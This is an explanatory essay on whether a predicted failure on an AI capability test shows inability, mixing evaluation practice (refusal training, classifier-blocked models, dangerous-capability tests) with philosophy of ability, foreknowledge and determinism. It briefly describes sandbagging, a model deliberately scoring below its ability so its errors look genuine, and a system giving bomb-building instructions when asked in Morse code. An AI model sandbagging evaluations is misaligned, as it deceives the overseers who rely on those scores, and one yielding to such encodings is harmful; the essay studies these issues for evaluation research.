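# Whether a Predicted Failure on a Capability Test Shows That an AI System Lacked the Ability

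## What does it mean to infer inability from a predicted failure?

A capability test measures how many of a set of tasks an AI system completes. Developers, governments and outside researchers run such tests to find out what a system can do. When a skill is dangerous, they usually hope to find that the system lacks it. People who know a system well can often predict the result. Whether a predicted failure shows that the system lacked the ability depends on how these systems work and on what "able" and "could have" mean, which philosophers have long debated.

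Suppose an evaluator gives the same hundred chemistry questions to two AI models. The first has learned a great deal of chemistry, but its developer trained it to refuse questions on the subject, so it refuses all of them. The second is a weak model that tries every question and gets every one wrong. Both score zero, and an observer who knew the history of both models would have predicted those scores with equal confidence. But the first model would pass if someone removed its refusal training, while the second fails without having had any such training.

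*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) reports both sorts of failure in chemistry tests. In one test, 11 models received requests for synthesis routes to molecules ranging from harmless to banned. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the requests for harmless molecules when the prompt gave the molecule as a structural formula in text. In another test, twelve models, not including Muse Spark, saw pairs of laboratory reactions that differed only in the catalyst and had to pick the catalyst more likely to work. None did significantly better than chance. Longer reasoning brought no significant gain on a companion test of whether a given reaction would succeed, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models lack the knowledge. From these results, one can predict that Muse Spark will refuse more requests and that models will keep choosing catalysts at about chance level,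 but only the prediction about catalysts depends on how much chemistry a model has learned.

### Models, prompts and tests

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The prompt is the text that a user or evaluator enters. For each next token, the model computes a set of probabilities, and the program draws one token from them. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter than the original run, on examples chosen to change the model's behaviour. A developer can use it to make the model refuse certain requests, and somebody else who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

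Evaluators rarely test a model's weights alone. They usually test them with code that builds prompts, calls outside tools and processes the model's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this code the harness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what goes into a result: the task and its answer format, the exact version of the model, the prompt template, the sampling settings, the tools, the budget of tokens or queries, and the metric that turns outputs into a score. The test setup is everything on that list that surrounds the weights and affects the output. A score always measures a model together with a setup, though people tend to quote it as if it measured the model alone.

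Dangerous-capability evaluations are capability tests for skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a system reliably behaves as intended. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model would enable a particular actor to accomplish, given the expertise, money and materials the actor already has. Unlike a low score on an ordinary benchmark, a low score here is good news for the developer, because it can be used to argue that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. The people reading the score therefore have some reason to want the failure to mean inability.

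### The inference

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. We knew that the system would fail the test.
2. It failed.
3. So it could not have succeeded. (This is the step in doubt.)

The premises are that the model failed the test and that someone predicted the failure. Both are true of the apologetic chemistry model and of the weak one. If the conclusion is a claim about what a model has learned to do, it is true only of the weak model, so the premises don't guarantee it.

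Inferring inability from a predicted failure requires a further premise, that the system would have succeeded if it had been able to. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which describes how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of manipulating people, counts a failed manipulation attempt in a test as evidence of likely incapacity. It also states the premise explicitly, noting that dangerous-capability evaluations assume the model is doing the task as well as it can. That assumption is plainly false for the apologetic chemistry model.

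A predicted failure can still be evidence of inability. It may raise the odds of inability a good deal or hardly at all, depending on what the observer knew. Someone who rejects fatalism, the doctrine that what will happen is already settled and nobody has the power to make it otherwise, can still slide from "we knew it would fail" to "it couldn't have passed".

Sometimes an evaluator predicts that a system will fail a test and skips it, perhaps because testing is expensive. No one has then observed a failure, so the conclusion that the system lacks the ability rests on the forecast alone. Readers may also later mistake the gap in the results table for a result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) considers a different kind of gap, areas where Indian models have no published scores. It concludes only that the public evidence is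 insufficient, because the missing scores could reflect either a missing ability or a lack of reporting. A gap left by a skipped test is ambiguous in a similar way, since the system might have passed.

More commonly, the evaluator predicts the failure, then runs the test and observes it. This confirms the forecast but not the inability, since the model in the chemistry example would have scored zero with or without the ability. The run also produces a transcript, in which a reader can easily tell a page of apologies from a page of botched reaction equations, though both score zero. The transcript is less helpful if the model is sandbagging, that is, scoring below its ability for strategic reasons, because its deliberate errors may look like genuine ones.

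A test's setup can also make a failure certain in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for risky subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they had arranged for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score for Fable 5 was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved the model from second place to 94th. Someone who knew that the classifier would block a question could predict that failure with certainty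 without learning anything about how Fable 5 would have answered.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar (competence) from the constrained form in which that knowledge appears in actual speech (performance). The distinction has since been extended to skills in general. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It argues that language model researchers almost always guard against mistaking success for competence, but seldom against mistaking failure for a lack of it. Inferring inability from a predicted failure risks the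 second mistake.

Here, "capability" and "ability" both mean what a system would reliably do, under suitable conditions, if its output were directed at the task. Performance is what it actually does on a given test. "Directed at the task" replaces "if it tried", which we would say of a person, and doesn't imply that the system is conscious or has desires. Philosophers disagree about how to make this kind of definition precise. Some would object to calling this an ability at all, because in one common usage only agents have abilities, while mere objects have dispositions, as a glass is disposed to break.

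Ordinary features of a test can hide competence. A child may fail a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can be mistaken, because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Van Duijn and colleagues give this example and a parallel for machines. A base model, which hasn't yet been fine-tuned into a chat assistant, may be unable to reply in the required format while still giving the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Someone who knows about the format problem can predict a score of zero with complete confidence. Refusal can also depend on format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models often refused open-ended questions on hazardous subjects, almost never refused the same questions as multiple choice, and got the often-refused ones right about as often as the rest.

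The most lopsided example comes from medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,122 lists of symptoms and asked them to name the most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of them. Its top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 0.36% of all cases, compared with 27.4% for Opus 4.8 and 20.9% for Opus 4.6, both older models. If those figures measured ability, Anthropic's newer and stronger model would have lost nearly all of its predecessors' skill at diagnosis. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt and resubmitted the refused cases, 104 were no longer refused, and the top diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of those. These cases were not a random sample, so the result can't be used to estimate accuracy on the other thousand or so, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fable 5 cannot diagnose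 rare diseases.

The refusals in that test came back as empty text with a refusal code, before the model had produced any answer. This is typical of a block placed on the model from outside, and nothing in the results shows that the refusals come from the model's weights. Fable 5 therefore differs from the hypothetical chemistry model, which was trained to refuse.

### General and specific ability

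The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a well-trained tennis player at the service line with a ball and a racquet. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. An equally well-trained player who has no racquet and is miles from any court lacks that specific ability. In another sense she can still serve, because she has the training and has done it many times. This is general ability, which a person keeps even when circumstances prevent its use. Anyone can predict with certainty that she won't hit a serve in the next five minutes, but nobody would conclude from this that she can't play tennis.

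Fable 5 behind its classifier is in much the same position as the player without a racquet. It "could not have succeeded" in the specific sense, because no correct answer from Fable 5 could get out under that setup. There is no support for saying so in the general sense. Much of the inference's appeal seems to come from this double meaning, since readers of the report take away the general claim when the evaluator has established only the specific one.

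The weak chemistry model lacks both the general and the specific ability. The apologetic model has the general ability, by the definition above, because it would answer correctly if its output were directed at the questions. Whether it also has the specific ability is less clear. It is like a tennis player who stands at the line with a racquet in hand but reliably never serves. One could say that refusal training removes the model's opportunity to answer, or that the opportunity remains and the training only determines what the model does with it.

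Which sense matters depends on the decision. A company that runs a model behind a filter needs to know what users can get the model to do with the filter in place, while a company about to publish the weights needs to know the model's general ability, because whoever downloads them will use a different setup. Developers take this into account. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that developers' biological tests have included "helpful-only" variants, which are versions of a model without the usual training to refuse.

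### Capability and propensity

What a system can do differs from what it tends to do, which evaluators call its propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes measuring capabilities, which shows what hazards a system could pose, from measuring propensities, which shows how likely the harm is. In chemistry, how much a model knows is a poor guide to whether it will refuse a harmful request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots models' scores on hazardous chemical knowledge against how often they refuse harmful chemical requests. Among models that scored above 0.6 on knowledge, some refused between 60% and 90% of the requests, while most refused fewer than 40%.

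Propensities also affect scores on tests that are meant to measure capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that has strong communication skills but little propensity to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. The paper tested four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of making claims beyond one's knowledge, and found that they produced predictable differences in task performance between systems of similar capability. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), supplies materials for measuring more propensities and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests taking them into account. A strong propensity makes a system's performance as predictable as a lack of skill does, so a confident prediction of failure does not show which of the two it is based on.

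### What a mistake costs

Evaluators who mistake a refusal for an inability miss a danger, because anyone who finds the right setup can still bring out the skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after the system's release. An evaluator who had seen that system refuse plainly worded requests could have correctly predicted that it would refuse the next one, yet wrongly concluded that it was unable to give the instructions. According to the same document, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

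The opposite mistake is to suspect a hidden skill behind every failure, including failures like those on the catalyst questions, where ignorance is the likelier explanation. This leads to restrictions against a danger that doesn't exist, and those restrictions can keep legitimate users from getting answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users. An update that August cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolbook biology. Anthropic had reason to impose the block because its own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. If the model had lacked that ability,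 the block would still have denied those users answers, but it would not have hindered anyone developing a weapon.

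## Does foreknowledge of a failure remove the ability to succeed?

Since at least the fifth century, philosophers have debated whether someone can still act differently if another being already knows what they will do. Most were writing about God, but their arguments require only a knower and a future event. One can therefore replace God with an evaluator and a sin with a failed test, and check how much of the reasoning still applies.

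### A misplaced "necessarily"

Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, finds an early version of this argument in a dialogue by Augustine. A character called Evodius worries that if God foresaw the first man's sin, the man had to sin and was not free to avoid it. By the same reasoning, if an evaluator knows a model will fail a test, the model must fail and so cannot pass.

The first step has two readings, which differ in what "necessarily" applies to:

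- Necessarily, if the evaluator knows that the model will fail, it will fail.
- If the evaluator knows that the model will fail, it will necessarily fail.

In symbols, with K for the evaluator's knowledge, F for the failure and □ for "necessarily", these are □(K → F) and K → □F. The first is true because of what "know" means. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if the model had passed, the evaluator would only have believed that it would fail. The argument needs the second, which doesn't follow from the first. Thomas Aquinas pointed out that, necessarily, if someone sees Socrates sitting, he is sitting, but that this doesn't make his sitting necessary. Swartz (1993) gives another example in *'The' Modal Fallacy*. If Paul has one daughter and two sons, then he has to have at least one son. Paul does have one daughter and two sons, but it doesn't follow that he had to have a son, since he might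 have had no children.

This mistake is called the modal scope fallacy. *Foreknowledge and free will*, an article that extends the puzzle to people who foresee one another's choices, concludes that the supposed conflict comes entirely from this fallacy. Plantinga disagrees. He calls Evodius's argument fallacious but thinks a second argument is much more powerful.

### The argument from the fixed past

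The second argument starts from the idea that nobody can do anything about the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets it out in ten steps. Suppose that Mary will answer her phone at nine tomorrow. A fact is "now-necessary" if it is beyond anyone's control in the way that past events are.

1. Yesterday God infallibly believed that Mary would answer.
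2. Whatever happened in the past is now-necessary.
3. So God's belief is now-necessary.
4. Necessarily, if God held that belief, Mary will answer. (This is what "infallibly" means.)
5. If one fact is now-necessary, and it necessarily implies a second, then the second is now-necessary too.
6. So it is now-necessary that Mary will answer.
7. If that is now-necessary, she cannot do otherwise.
8. So she cannot do otherwise.
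9. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.
10. So Mary will not answer freely.

Step 5, the transfer of necessity principle, lets the argument avoid Evodius's mistake. "Necessarily" in step 4 applies to the whole conditional, as it should, and the necessity of Mary's answering comes from the fixed past instead.

Philosophers generally agree that this argument, or something close to it, is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Critics reject premise 1 for different reasons. Some, following Aristotle, hold that statements about an undecided future are not yet true, so there is no truth about it for God to believe. Boethius and Aquinas placed God outside time, so his beliefs are not held at a particular time such as yesterday. Open theists accept that infallible foreknowledge would rule out freedom, but they hold that humans are free and conclude that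 God has no such foreknowledge.

William of Ockham rejected premise 2. He held that only facts strictly about the past are fixed, and that God's belief is partly about tomorrow, like the fact that someone has just visited Paris for the last time. Plantinga adds that Mary may have the power to let the phone ring, and that if she let it ring, God would have believed something else yesterday. She would not be changing the past, since there would only ever have been one. On a related view, the dependence solution, God believes Mary will answer *because* she will, so the belief can't settle the matter before she does. The philosopher Patrick Todd objects that if God had punished someone yesterday for a future act, the punishment would depend on the act in the same way, yet it would surely be fixed.

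Few philosophers reject premise 5, though Duns Scotus and Luis de Molina may have. Augustine arguably rejected premise 9, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969 with cases like this one. A neurosurgeon secretly implants a device that will make a woman commit a murder if she shows signs of deciding against it. She decides to commit the murder on her own, so the device never acts. She seems to have acted freely, although she could not have done otherwise. If she did act freely, the argument fails to show that foreknowledge removes freedom. But rejecting premise 9 does not block step 8, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could have passed needs to examine the earlier premises.

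### Forecasts that could be wrong

The argument for theological fatalism does not depend on God's goodness or power. In *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism*, Zagzebski (2025) applies the same argument to any being whose beliefs about human choices are infallible. She finds the result bizarre. If a being that had always been right about the future became infallible, every future event would seem to become necessary at that moment. Ordinarily a statement's truth comes first and someone's knowledge of it second, so it is hard to see how improving the knower could change what is known.

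Evaluators don't have infallible beliefs. One who has watched a model fail 500 similar tasks may be 99% confident that it will fail the next. If it does fail, then on most current accounts of knowledge, she would have known that it would. But the model could have passed even though she held that belief, so step 4 is false of her. Her belief is a fixed fact about the past, but it doesn't entail anything about the model's result. The encyclopedia makes the same point about someone who knows from good evidence when university classes will start. The start date could have changed, and the person would then have been wrong.

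A more accurate prediction doesn't help the fatalist's argument. If the evaluator were 99.99% confident of failure, a pass would surprise her more, but step 4 would still be false because it requires that she could not be wrong. If her evidence includes good reasons to think the model lacks the skill, those reasons support a finding of inability, but her prediction adds no further support.

### Running a copy first

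An evaluator can predict that a model will fail a test by first giving the test to an exact copy, which nobody can do with a person. Suppose she fixes the prompt, the rest of the test setup and the seed, which is the number that determines the sequence of random draws used in sampling. Suppose also that the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. If the copy fails on Monday, she knows that the original will fail on Tuesday.

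This looks much more like the fatalist's argument. Monday's failure is in the past and, given how the machine works, it guarantees Tuesday's. But Monday's run does not cause Tuesday's failure. Both failures result from the same weights, prompt and seed, so Tuesday's result would have been the same if nobody had run the test on Monday. If anything deprives the model of the ability to pass, then, it is determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possible future. And if determinism removes that ability, it does so whether or not anyone has run a copy of the model first.

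Philosophers have long asked whether people could ever do otherwise if determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is one of the best-known arguments that they could not. It uses an operator N, where Np means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about it. Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment in the remote past, L the laws of nature, and F the fact that a certain person fails at something today.

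1. □((H ∧ L) → F). This follows from determinism.
2. □(H → (L → F)). This is the same claim rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → F)). Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
4. NH. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → F), from 3 and 4.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NF, from 5 and 6.

Steps 5 and 7 use van Inwagen's rule β, which lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p → q). It plays the same role here as the transfer of necessity did in the theological fatalist's argument. In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to this sort of reasoning. Suppose someone could toss a coin but doesn't. She can't control how it lands, so she has no choice about its not landing heads and no choice about its not landing tails. But she does have a choice about whether it lands neither way, since she could toss it. Defenders repaired the argument by requiring that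 p *necessarily* imply q, and according to the encyclopedia, the repaired principle appears to have no counterexample.

Philosophers who accept the conclusion are called incompatibilists, because they hold that determinism is incompatible with the ability to do otherwise. Their case rests on two claims that most people accept without argument, that the past is over and that nobody can change the laws of nature. It doesn't depend on a mistake about the word "necessarily" or treat a forecast as a force acting on the person. Many incompatibilists want to know whether a person deserves blame for an act that was already determined before she was born, and for that question it makes sense to hold the actual past fixed. The encyclopedia quotes Carl Ginet's phrase that "freedom is the freedom to add to the given past".

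If the incompatibilists' argument is right, the model could not have passed Tuesday's run, given the entire past and the laws of nature. On a very strict reading of specific ability, the model therefore lacked the specific ability to pass, but the argument does not show that it lacked the general ability. An incompatibilist can say that a sleeping pianist in a deterministic world could not have been playing at that moment, and still accept that she knows how to play the piano.

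In a deterministic world, the argument also implies that no model that failed a test could have passed it, whatever caused the failure. This applies equally to the chemistry model that refuses every question and the one that never learned any chemistry, so the argument cannot help an evaluator tell them apart. By the same reasoning, a model that passed could not have failed.

### Which facts does "can" hold fixed?

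Compatibilists think that people in a deterministic world can do things they don't do. David Lewis gave one influential account of how. Nguyen, in *Unable to Do the Impossible*, quotes his view that to say something can happen "means that its happening is compossible with certain facts", where "compossible" means jointly possible and the context determines which facts count. Lewis used himself as an example. He could speak Finnish, compared with an ape, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it. But he also couldn't speak Finnish, and advised against taking him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. Both statements were true at once because the second took more facts into account.

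The replayed model works the same way. If the weights, prompt, seed and machine all stay fixed, the model cannot pass on Tuesday. If the seed may vary, it can pass as long as some other seed leads to the right answer, and varying the prompt too adds more ways to succeed. "It can pass" and "it cannot pass" are both correct under different conditions, so an evaluator who reports either should say what she held fixed.

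Lewis also answered the fatalist. He was not going to vote Republican that autumn, and a fatalist would argue that he could not, because it had been true for centuries that he would not. Lewis replied that this is really a fact about the future that looks like a fact about the past, and that we leave such facts out when we ask what somebody can do. "On Monday it was already true that the model would fail on Tuesday" is a fact of this kind. If we held such facts fixed, we would have to conclude that no system can ever do anything except what it does.

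The consequence argument holds fixed the actual past and the actual laws of nature, so compatibilists need a different reply to it. Lewis gave one in 1981. As Nguyen summarises it, someone who is sitting down in a deterministic world can stand up, and if she did, either the initial conditions or the laws would have been slightly different. Lewis distinguished this from the power to break a law of nature, since her standing up would neither break a law nor cause anything else to break one. Incompatibilists can reply that this describes how things would be if she stood, while the dispute is about whether she can stand. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini make a similar objection to the dependence solution to theological fatalism.

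Holding fewer facts fixed makes it easier for a claim that a system "can" do something to be true, and for language models it soon becomes too easy. When the program samples from every token, each finite text has a nonzero probability, so even the weak chemistry model's weights are compatible with a perfect score by luck. Ability in the sense used here requires reliable success as well as compatibility with the weights.

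People sometimes fail at things they can reliably do. In his lecture *Ifs and Cans*, J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it in exactly the conditions he faced, not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, or if the green had been smoother. If determinism is true and "exactly" includes the state of every nerve and blade of grass, the miss was inevitable, and incompatibilists will say that he is mistaken. On a more ordinary reading he is right, because he is good at short putts and this was one of them.

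Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 999 out of 1,000 random seeds. By running a copy of the model with the remaining seed, an evaluator can predict with certainty that the original will answer incorrectly with that seed. It would still be odd to conclude that the model can't answer the question, just as it would be odd to conclude from one miss that a golfer can't make the shot.

### Can anyone be able to do the impossible?

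In all these cases success was possible in the widest sense, because the laws of nature or the remote past might have been different, and then the person or model would have succeeded. Spencer (2016), in *Able to Do the Impossible*, argues that someone can be able to do even something that is metaphysically impossible for her to do, meaning that there is no way the world could have been in which she does it. If this is right, even a proof that a system could not have succeeded would not always show that it lacked the ability.

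His main example is a bright student called G in a deterministic world. Her physics class covers a proposition, h ∧ l, that completely describes the initial conditions of the universe (h) and its laws (l). Many of her classmates learn it, but G is at home with flu that day and never comes to believe it.

It is impossible for G to know h ∧ l. Because her world is deterministic, h ∧ l implies everything that happens in it, including that G never believes h ∧ l. To know it she would have to believe it, but if she believed it, it would be false, and nobody can know something false. Yet Spencer judges that she is as able to know it as her classmates are. They are no cleverer than she is, and the proposition is not too long or complicated for her.

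The case threatens what Spencer calls the poss-ability principle, that a person is able to do something only if it is possible for her to do it. According to Spencer, some of the main arguments for incompatibilism use this principle as a premise.

Nguyen, who assumes for the sake of argument that compatibilism is true, replies that the judgment about G costs too much. Besides the poss-ability principle, it would force us to give up three others:

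- If someone would fail at a thing no matter what she tried, she cannot do it.
- If doing one thing necessarily goes along with doing another, anyone who can do the first can do the second. Knowing h ∧ l and proving that 2 is odd are both impossible for G, so in every possible world she does both or neither. If she could do the first, she could prove that 2 is odd.
- Nobody can know a proposition which implies that she doesn't know it.

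Nguyen thinks it seems that G could have known because people rely on the principle that two agents who are intrinsically alike, under the same laws and in matching situations, must have the same abilities. He offers a counterexample in which Ann has an exact duplicate, Alice. Of the two, only Alice can write an autobiography without writing about Ann's life.

He also suspects a confusion between a description and what it actually describes. G could perhaps have learned the initial conditions and laws, *whatever they then turned out to be*. But if she had gone to class, they would have been slightly different, so she would have learned a slightly different proposition. Similarly, even if Sultan Kösen is the tallest man alive and Jones could grow to be the tallest man alive, Jones can't become Sultan Kösen.

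Hausmann (2023), in *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible*, attacks Spencer's thesis directly. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, anything would follow from an impossibility. So if G knew h ∧ l, life on earth would become a paradise, with nobody harmed and everyone consenting. If she is able to know it, she is able to do something that would bring about paradise, which is not credible. By the same logic, her knowing it would also turn the earth into a hell. Hausmann argues that the first consequence makes it true that she ought to know h ∧ l and the second makes it false, which is a contradiction.

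Much depends on whether everything would follow from an impossibility. Hausmann discusses a well-known counterexample, the claim that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, all the sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would have cared. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, yet the claim sounds false. He replies that the claim is true in the standard systems, and that he can restate his argument in terms of what an act *necessarily* implies. The restatement seems weaker than he allows. When a friend boasts that he can bring about paradise, we disbelieve him because we imagine his act producing it, whereas an impossible act implies paradise only in the sense that it implies everything.

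Gordon (2021), in *The Poss-Ability Principle, G-Cases, and Fitch Propositions*, avoids that assumption. He imagines an idealised G who sees every consequence of what she knows. If she knew h ∧ l, she would also know that she didn't know it, which is absurd. Gordon argues that if the ideal G cannot know h ∧ l, the ordinary G can't either, since being ignorant of a proposition's consequences doesn't help anyone know it. Together, the objections make a good case against Spencer. Nguyen's are the hardest to answer because they rely on principles that most accounts of ability assume.

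Even if the critics are entirely right, a predicted failure does not by itself show that a model lacks the ability to pass. It is possible for a model to pass an ordinary chemistry test, so the poss-ability principle gives no reason to deny that it could. To create a case like G's, an evaluator would have to rig the test. She might run a copy of the model on a question with two options, see that it picks B, and apply the rule that the right answer is whichever one this program, with this prompt and seed, does not give. Another model could pass by answering A. The original cannot, because it would have to produce an output that its own program does not produce on that input, which is mathematically impossible. If Nguyen is right, the model lacks the ability to pass that test, but this inability comes from the marking rule and is not evidence of how much the model knows.

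### The agent's options and the observer's predictions

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a version of this problem called Newcomb's problem. A person is offered two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. People who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, while those who take both win $11,000. Yet whatever is in the boxes, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

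Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but both camps assume that she can take either one box or both. If the prediction had removed one of these options, there would be no choice to argue about. Lewis favoured taking both. He accepted that people who took one box tended to leave richer, but replied that he had never had a choice about getting a million, because the million was already missing when he chose. The prediction had affected what he could win, but he could still take one box or both. With a perfect predictor, no one could take both boxes and find the million, but it isn't obvious that this removes either choice. An incompatibilist may answer that if the predictor is perfect because the chooser is deterministic, only one choice was ever open, but in that case determinism, rather than the prediction, ruled out the other.

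A related dispute is whether someone can assign a probability to doing an act while still treating it as a live option. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi among those who deny that this is possible, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who think it is. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi uses a bet to argue his case. Suppose someone prefers option a to option b, and a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays S if she chooses a and nothing if she chooses b. She can guarantee the payout by buying the bet and choosing a, so she should be willing to pay any price up to S. If what people will pay for bets measures their degrees of belief, she is certain that she will choose a. But then b is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her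 own options while deliberating. Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that her willingness to buy the bet *and* choose a doesn't show what she would pay for the bet by itself.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek thinks it is harmless for people to assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. Suppose someone torn between two job offers hears that one university has raised its salary by $10,000. She will naturally think she is more likely to go there, even though she hasn't made up her mind. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of that view and attribute some of the apparent disputes to terminology.

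The dispute is about predicting one's own choices, so it gives an evaluator no reason to wait for the outcome. Hájek points out that his opponents accept that onlookers can assign probabilities to someone's choices while regarding her as a free agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* also considers a claim that would restrict onlookers, which is that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about her and her circumstances, and even if she decides without any randomness. If that were true, a model whose every answer could be predicted by running a copy would not be free, but it might still have the ability being tested, such as skill at chemistry.

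Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains how a deterministic chooser can still have open options. A simple planning program works out which states it could reach from its current one through its available actions. It has to evaluate several actions before selecting one, and it marks the states they lead to as reachable, including those it will reject. "I could do X" means, roughly, that the speaker has found a chain of actions leading to X and would get there if she wanted to. In this sense, a man who would never choose to jump off a cliff could jump, although it may be physically impossible that he will.

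The essay contrasts this with a second meaning of "could", that an event has some small probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" uses the second meaning, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" uses the first. An evaluator who has seen a copy fail can rule out a pass, so she can correctly say that the original could not pass in the second sense. The original may still have been able to pass in the first sense.

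The planning account has a technical gap. To compare its options, a deterministic program must work out what would happen if it gave an output that it will not give, and such an output may be mathematically impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped to develop, requires an account of what would follow from impossibilities, and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one. The logic that Hausmann relies on would not fill this gap, because it implies both that the program would win if it gave the impossible output and that it would lose, so the program could not compare that option with any other.

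The account also applies only to systems that represent and compare options. A language model can answer a chemistry question wrongly without first considering the right answer. If it was still able to answer correctly, that ability can't consist in having marked the right answer as reachable.

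## What is it for a model to be able to do something it does not do?

On most philosophical accounts, whether someone has an ability depends on what would happen in other circumstances. A sleeping pianist can play because she would play if she woke up and sat down at a piano. Similarly, if the chemistry model that refuses every question is able to answer them, there must be other circumstances in which it would. It is hard to say which circumstances count.

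### If it tried, it would

According to the conditional analysis, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the idea to David Hume, who thought we have liberty as long as we move if we choose to move and stay still if we choose to stay still. For a model, "trying" means producing output directed at the task.

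The analysis gives plausible results for the two chemistry models. The model that refuses is able to answer correctly, because it would do so if it tried, while the weak model is not, because it does try and gets everything wrong.

Austin's golfer is a problem for the analysis, though. She tried to hole the short putt and missed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, and the analysis implies that she was unable to. Its defenders can reply that it covers only specific ability, and that she keeps her general ability to hole short putts. Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that if someone tries to pick up a coin and it slips from her fingers, we would still have to say that she lacked even the specific ability to pick it up.

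Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is more damaging. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. They remind him of drops of blood, and his aversion is so strong that he cannot touch one. It may still be true that he would take one if he chose to, because he would choose to only if he didn't have the aversion. The conditional is then true even though he lacks the ability. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, prefers the examples of a coma patient, who would raise her arm if she intended to, and a brainwashed cult member, who would leave if she wanted to. We could also require that the person be able to try, but that is another ability, and if we analyse it the same way, we learn only that she would try if she tried to try.

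A model trained to refuse may be like Lehrer with the sweets, depending on how far its refusals extend. If it refuses plainly worded questions but answers reworded ones, it can evidently try, and the objection doesn't apply. If no prompt gets it to try, "it would answer if it tried" may be true in the same unhelpful way as "he would take one if he chose to".

### Masks and finks

Philosophers ran into similar problems with dispositions such as fragility when they tried to define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. A fragile glass stuffed with styrofoam won't break when struck, because the packaging masks its fragility. Another fragile glass might turn to steel whenever something was about to hit it. Philosophers call its fragility finkish, because the conditions that would test it also remove it. A sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile would still break when struck if it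 were wired to explosives that went off on impact. Philosophers call this kind of case a mimic.

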